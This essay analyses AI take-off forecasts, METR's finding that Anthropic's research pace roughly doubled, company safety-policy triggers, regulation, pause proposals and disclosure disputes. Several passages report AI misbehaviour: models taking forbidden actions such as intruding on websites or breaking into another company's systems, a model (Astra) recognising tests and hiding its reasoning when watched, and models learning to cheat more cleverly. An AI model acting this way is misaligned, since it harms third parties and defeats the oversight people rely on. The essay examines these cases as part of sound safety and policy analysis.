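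METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. This implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On that estimate, AI's contribution was at least twice as large as Greenblatt expected. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that smaller rise, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, and Greenblatt was right. People are therefore revising their forecasts in response to an uncertain outcome.

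The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler model, which predicted that nearly all AI research would be automated in about 2032, some five years later than the AI Futures Project now expects. Neither forecast can be scored yet. Kwa's model predates METR's investigation.

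In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fall far behind.

### Do insiders know more?

Company staff see unreleased models and experimental results months before outsiders do, so they should predict the next year more accurately. Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from 2029 to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. Inside information may explain the change, although ChatGPT came out at about the same time and changed many outsiders' views too.

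METR's investigation was the main reason Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi objects that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, so forecasters should have changed their minds already. But an outsider could reasonably trust a company's account of itself less than an investigation by people who did not work there.

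Evidence from inside AI developers has also made some outsiders more sceptical. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On real work, which is messier than a benchmark, AI completed much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons implied. The gap widened between June and October 2026. METR's result concerned well-specified tasks, so AI could be improving twice as fast on those while progressing more slowly on the rest of a researcher's job.

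High expectations help AI companies attract investors, customers and staff, which gives their leaders a reason to forecast rapid progress. Companies may also want to avoid scrutiny, which gives them a reason to understate progress. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the company's acceleration. It is hard to predict which motive will be stronger. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because hacking ability would alarm regulators. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason respondents underestimated the result.

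Outsiders also see only what companies choose to release. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report because it was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Critics in the article doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Public attention also favors insiders with dramatic forecasts. In April the AI Futures Project gave limited weight to company researchers who expected automation soon, because many other researchers expected it later.

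The record supports taking company leaders' short-range forecasts seriously, with some allowance for delays, but gives much less support to their longer forecasts. Leaders see the next model early, but they can't tell from it whether ideas will become harder to find two or three years later, and their companies have no more experience of a take-off than anyone else.

### Anthropic's three futures

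In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described three possible futures instead of giving a date. In one, progress stalls because bigger training runs bring smaller gains, or because chips and electricity run short, while existing AI spreads through the economy. Of this future, Anthropic wrote, "we don't believe it's likely". In another, AI does most of the work of AI development, but people still choose research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thought it was "likely heading into this scenario". The third is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic called "plausible".

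These words rank the futures by likelihood but are almost impossible to score. One reader could take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. If people are still directing AI research in 2028, a 55% forecast would get a Brier penalty of 0.20 and a 90% forecast only 0.01. "Plausible" is even vaguer, since it could mean 5% or 50%. A company could also pass through the second future on its way to full autonomy, so autonomous RSI could arrive without proving Anthropic wrong.

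Other statements in the essay are easier to check. Anthropic expected Claude to write better code than the company's engineers within the year. It also wrote that, if the trend in time horizons held, in 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks.

### What a short record can reveal

Testing calibration well takes dozens of resolved questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, which could make the forecaster look overconfident. Almost no questions about AGI and take-off have resolved. The forecasts that have come due mostly concern benchmarks and revenue a year or two ahead.

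The resolved questions are also not independent of one another. Scores on FrontierMath, time horizons and company revenue all depended partly on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Anyone who expected it to continue did well on all of them, whether or not they understood its causes well. When change is slow, predicting little change works better. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Experts and superforecasters also differed little in accuracy.

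Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo moved his median later in early 2025 because of an argument Lifland had helped develop, and later lowered an estimate of how fast uplift was growing out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Lifland attributes one of his own changes partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Agreement among such forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people working separately.

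Forecasters can have good reason to revise often, but one who has taken account of all the evidence should be unable to predict the direction of the next revision. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen about 3% of the time, so Lifland was probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. The later changes went in both directions, as one would expect from someone responding to surprises.

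A single surprise can still help to choose between models. The AI Futures Project's August model gave a 4% chance to the acceleration METR reported. Events that a well-calibrated model gives a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so the acceleration does not by itself refute the August model. But if another model had given it a 40% chance, the result would raise the odds of that model relative to the August model tenfold.

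The group's November forecast should provide a more direct test when 2027 ends. It applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, so it can't be scored if someone does.

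## What should be done when take-off speed is uncertain?

METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, but possibly as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast. Companies and governments therefore need safeguards that still work if progress turns out faster than they expect. They disagree about how much to give up for that protection, and outsiders can see little of the evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

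### How speed makes a plan out of date

Suppose a company tests its best model for dangerous abilities every six months. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, which is METR's main benchmark estimate, nearly a year's worth of progress at the old pace happens between tests. If it is 3 times as fast, a year and a half's worth does. The table also gives the progress between tests in points on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, which rose by about 13.6 points a year on its earlier trend.

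| Pace compared with the old one | Old-pace progress between tests | AECI points gained between tests | Test interval that would hold six months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6.8 | 6 months |
| 1.3 | 7.8 months | 8.8 | 4.6 months |
| 1.9 | 11.4 months | 12.9 | 3.2 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 20.4 | 2 months |

At 1.9 times the old pace, models gain about 6 points more between tests than the schedule allows for. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend in April 2026, so models would make an unplanned jump of about that size between each test and the next.

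Testing more often helps only up to a point. If a thorough test takes six weeks and progress is three times as fast as before, then by the time the results arrive, the company's newest model will be ahead of the tested one by what used to be 18 weeks of progress. A company could instead run a test whenever its capability index has risen by a set number of points. That schedule adjusts to the pace of progress, but it requires an index that can still measure improvement, and models already score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

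Some plans have already failed in this way. Anthropic has given software maintainers 90 days to fix a serious vulnerability before making it public, but will give them 30 days for reports sent from January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The 90-day deadline made sense when nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but AI has changed that. A shorter deadline doesn't make maintainers work faster, though, and Anthropic is still holding reports of serious flaws that they had not resolved after more than 90 days.

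Public reporting also lags behind AI progress. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication, but its team issued an extra update that October. Between the two, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

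### Two ways to be wrong

Preparing for a fast take-off that never comes can delay useful medicines and software, and it may let less careful competitors take the lead. Officials who prepared for a false alarm may also ignore the next warning. Failing to prepare for a fast take-off that does come could be much worse, because people might lose the ability to correct the mistake.

Suppose a precaution costs c, an unprepared fast take-off would do harm H with probability p, and the precaution would prevent a share r of that harm. The precaution is worth its cost if

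p × r × H > c.

If H is 100 times c, a precaution that prevents a fifth of the harm is worthwhile when p is above 5%. If it prevents only a fiftieth, p has to be above 50%. So two people who agree on the probability of a fast take-off can disagree about a pause if one expects the whole world to observe it and the other expects rivals to ignore it.

Estimates of the danger are personal judgements. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that Beth Barnes, who heads METR, thinks even a 1% chance of an AI takeover is too high a risk to accept for getting AI's benefits sooner. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, estimates a roughly 50% chance of a takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

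Some precautions require so few resources that they are justified at almost any probability of a fast take-off. They include measuring how much AI speeds up research, protecting models from theft, and working out how companies could prove to each other that they had slowed down. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of frontier companies ask for little more than this. They call on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi.

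However, such tools take time to build, and they may lose their value if governments wait until they are sure they need them. If inspections took two years to set up and a take-off lasted one, a government that waited for the take-off to begin would not have inspections in place until at least a year after it ended.

Slowing down also gets more expensive as companies commit to growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, in a November 2026 filing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, so Anthropic owes about $1.4 billion a week whether or not it is training a new model. A pause would not waste all of this money, because the company could use the chips to serve customers instead. But Common Dreams'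 opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that such commitments give a company with public shareholders a powerful incentive never to pause.

### How company policies turn forecasts into triggers

The leading developers publish safety policies that name dangerous capabilities, describe how the company will recognise them, and list the safeguards it should then have in place. Strong safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits until it has observed the capability will start too late. If a company needed six months of data to confirm that its pace of progress had doubled, it would by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

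Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set triggers for AI that speeds up AI research, but at different points. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of capability progress, or the company expects it to | Risk reports and review by senior leaders |
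| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety review |
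| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's trigger but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's highest one. Whether it met Google DeepMind's first trigger would depend on what "substantially" means. The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI fixes its comparison at 2024, but a "historical rate" can rise as fast years are included in it, making each new acceleration look smaller.

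Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the update among the changes to its policy. In an early version of its share prospectus, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

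Acting on an expectation is sensible when safeguards take months to build, but it makes the declaration hard to check. Outsiders would need Anthropic's underlying forecast, with dates and a margin of error, to find out later whether its expectation was right.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher safety standard and said that no incident had prompted it. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company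 will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. At 1.9 times the old pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as 11 weeks did before.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3 of its safety policy, introduced earlier in 2026, dropped a promise not to move ahead when that would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that keeping the promise while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments, and considers its most important parts to be a risk report every three to six months, a published safety roadmap, and points at which senior leaders can veto a big advance.

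OpenAI's policy has a similar gap. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the company's 2025 framework lets it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A company that stops alone may achieve little besides losing its influence. But if every developer reserves the right to match the least careful one, the triggers are weakest during a close race, when they would matter most.

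### What the law asks about forecasts and internal use

The European Union asks most directly for forecasts. Developers can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and, for most kinds of severe risk, estimate when they will build a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The code also covers risks that arise while a model is still in development. A developer could meet these requirements without forecasting how much its own research will speed up, because the estimates concern risk tiers.

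Regulators also need people who can judge such estimates. The European Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help its staff recognise signs that AI models are evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times.

US state laws focus more on what companies do with models before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. If progress became three times as fast, each quarterly summary would have to cover what used to be nine months of progress. New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks. Neither law requires companies to predict when a capability will arrive.

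A published framework does not necessarily restrict a company much. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. Such rules are especially relevant to take-off because companies use the models that speed up research internally, often months before releasing them.

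### Halt, slow down or carry on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop developing more powerful AI until people understand how it works. Engineers usually learn from failures, but that is impossible if a single failure leaves nobody able to try again. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to cause such a failure, and in a fast take-off a developer could pass that point between two tests. If so, slowing down only postpones the disaster. During a halt, people could still use today's models, which, as Rodriguez argues, could transform science and medicine even if no successors were built.

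Some legislators have proposed bans along these lines. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes two bills that would prohibit artificial superintelligence, one from the British MP Alex Sobel and another from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States.

The main difficulty with a halt is enforcement. It has to bind everyone able to build such a system, and regulators have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone trains it. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", an ability that nobody can yet forecast from a training plan. Regulators could limit training compute instead, but better algorithms would let developers do more within the limit. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of 27 times as much compute after three years. It is also unclear when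 a halt would end, since even the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for within a decade would not explain a model's goals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, which would give safety measures time to catch up without any company having to fall behind alone. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to providing this access whatever its rivals did. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia head Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

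Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown must be verifiable because "a bad actor" could otherwise use it "to jump ahead in secret" (quoted in WTOP News, *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow*, 2026). In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei proposed making much of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and regulators could block either step. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) and control the pace of development.

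Christiano's lectures predict much faster progress within a year or two and suggest that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. Waiting could be better if AI is about to make safety researchers much more productive, because a month gained by slowing down next year could then be more useful than a month gained now. But this depends on companies being able to slow down next year and trusting the AI systems doing the safety research.

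Critics doubt that the proposed evaluators could enforce anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. A bank supervisor's authority, by contrast, comes from the law. This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation, and Amodei's November proposals answer it only if legislators adopt them. Anthropic's own conduct is a second problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. The six-week delay, announced a month after that analysis, shows that Anthropic will accept a short delay on its own.

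Developers have mostly moved forward in steps and tried to learn from each release, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Supporters argue that real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss, ideally while models are still too weak to do great harm. Researchers also need capable models to study how capable models fail. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models that took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests, including intruding on websites. Tahiti Infos reports that none of these incidents had serious consequences. The companies could then respond, as OpenAI did when it paused its biggest training run for several weeks to tighten security after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking.

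Developers can learn in steps only if the steps are small and the feedback is accurate. If progress is faster, models change more between equally spaced releases, and the strongest ones may spend months in internal use before the public learns anything from them. Feedback is also getting worse. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer relying on such feedback could draw the wrong lesson from every step.

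David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took the view in October 2025 that a fast take-off is too doubtful to justify restraint. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports his argument that predictions of doom had proved wrong and that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market that encourages innovation. Restraint has definite drawbacks now, while its benefits are uncertain and come later. It may also protect established companies from competition, and Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. Later evidence gives his position some support, since most inputs to take-off models are close to guesses and the acceleration METR found was on tasks with clear goals and checkable results.

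But doubt about a fast take-off is not evidence for a slow one. Sacks was also speaking a year before METR's investigation. Even the low end of METR's range, 1.3, means that a plan based on the old pace is already out of date. The uncertainty is a good reason not to make the large sacrifices a halt would require, but it is a poor reason not to measure the pace or prepare ways to slow it, since these require little sacrifice. The Trump administration's position has also shifted. Trump floated further controls on AI development after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*.

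### Who gets to see the evidence?

People who hold any of these positions could test their assumptions better with data that only the companies have. But publishing that data might make the problem worse. METR's investigation of Anthropic showed how hard this conflict is to resolve. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

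Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

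The argument could be right even though it is convenient for Anthropic. Amodei says the gap between leading US companies is often only a few months, and the gap between US and Chinese models is six to 12 months. A company with weaker safeguards could close such a gap quickly if it learned which changes had doubled Anthropic's pace. But the argument is much stronger for methods than for results, because a rival learns far less from how fast a score rose than from a description of the training technique that raised it.

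Critics reply that the public now has to take METR's word for the conclusion. According to Infobae, METR concedes that its report does not make the evidence transparent and that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who found that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the danger very seriously, also wants far more concrete evidence made public, so people who disagree about take-off share an interest in disclosure.

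Cotra had made a more general case before the investigation ended. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned in training to pass them. Without agreed standards, an auditor can offer only an expert opinion. Before such standards can develop, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, which confidential access for a few evaluators does not allow.

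Publishing results while keeping methods secret would help. Anthropic has started to do this with an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction. It reached that level on 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also disclosed that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July. It suggested that other companies publish comparable figures, but acknowledged that they have no standard way to measure them. But a company's own summary is not enough, as the understated public version of Anthropic's August risk report showed.

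PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR plan under which developers would disclose more about their training and about the abilities of models they have not released. The most sensitive information would go only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that requiring these disclosures might leak secrets, or discourage companies from looking for risks they would then have to report. In 2025, METR also asked the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. Later, in October 2026, it proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

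Confidential review protects secrets better than publication, but it needs enough qualified reviewers. METR has struggled to hire them even after raising large sums, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Mowshowitz also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give elected officials the unredacted report without making it public.

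The most radical answer is *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and let each other see all AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, roughly, everyone could see anything one researcher could see. Any country or company could then copy a technique that made research faster, which is what McCandlish fears. But others would also see them using it and could agree to ban it. If companies opened their research without such an agreement, they would spread the speed-up and nobody would have the power to stop it.
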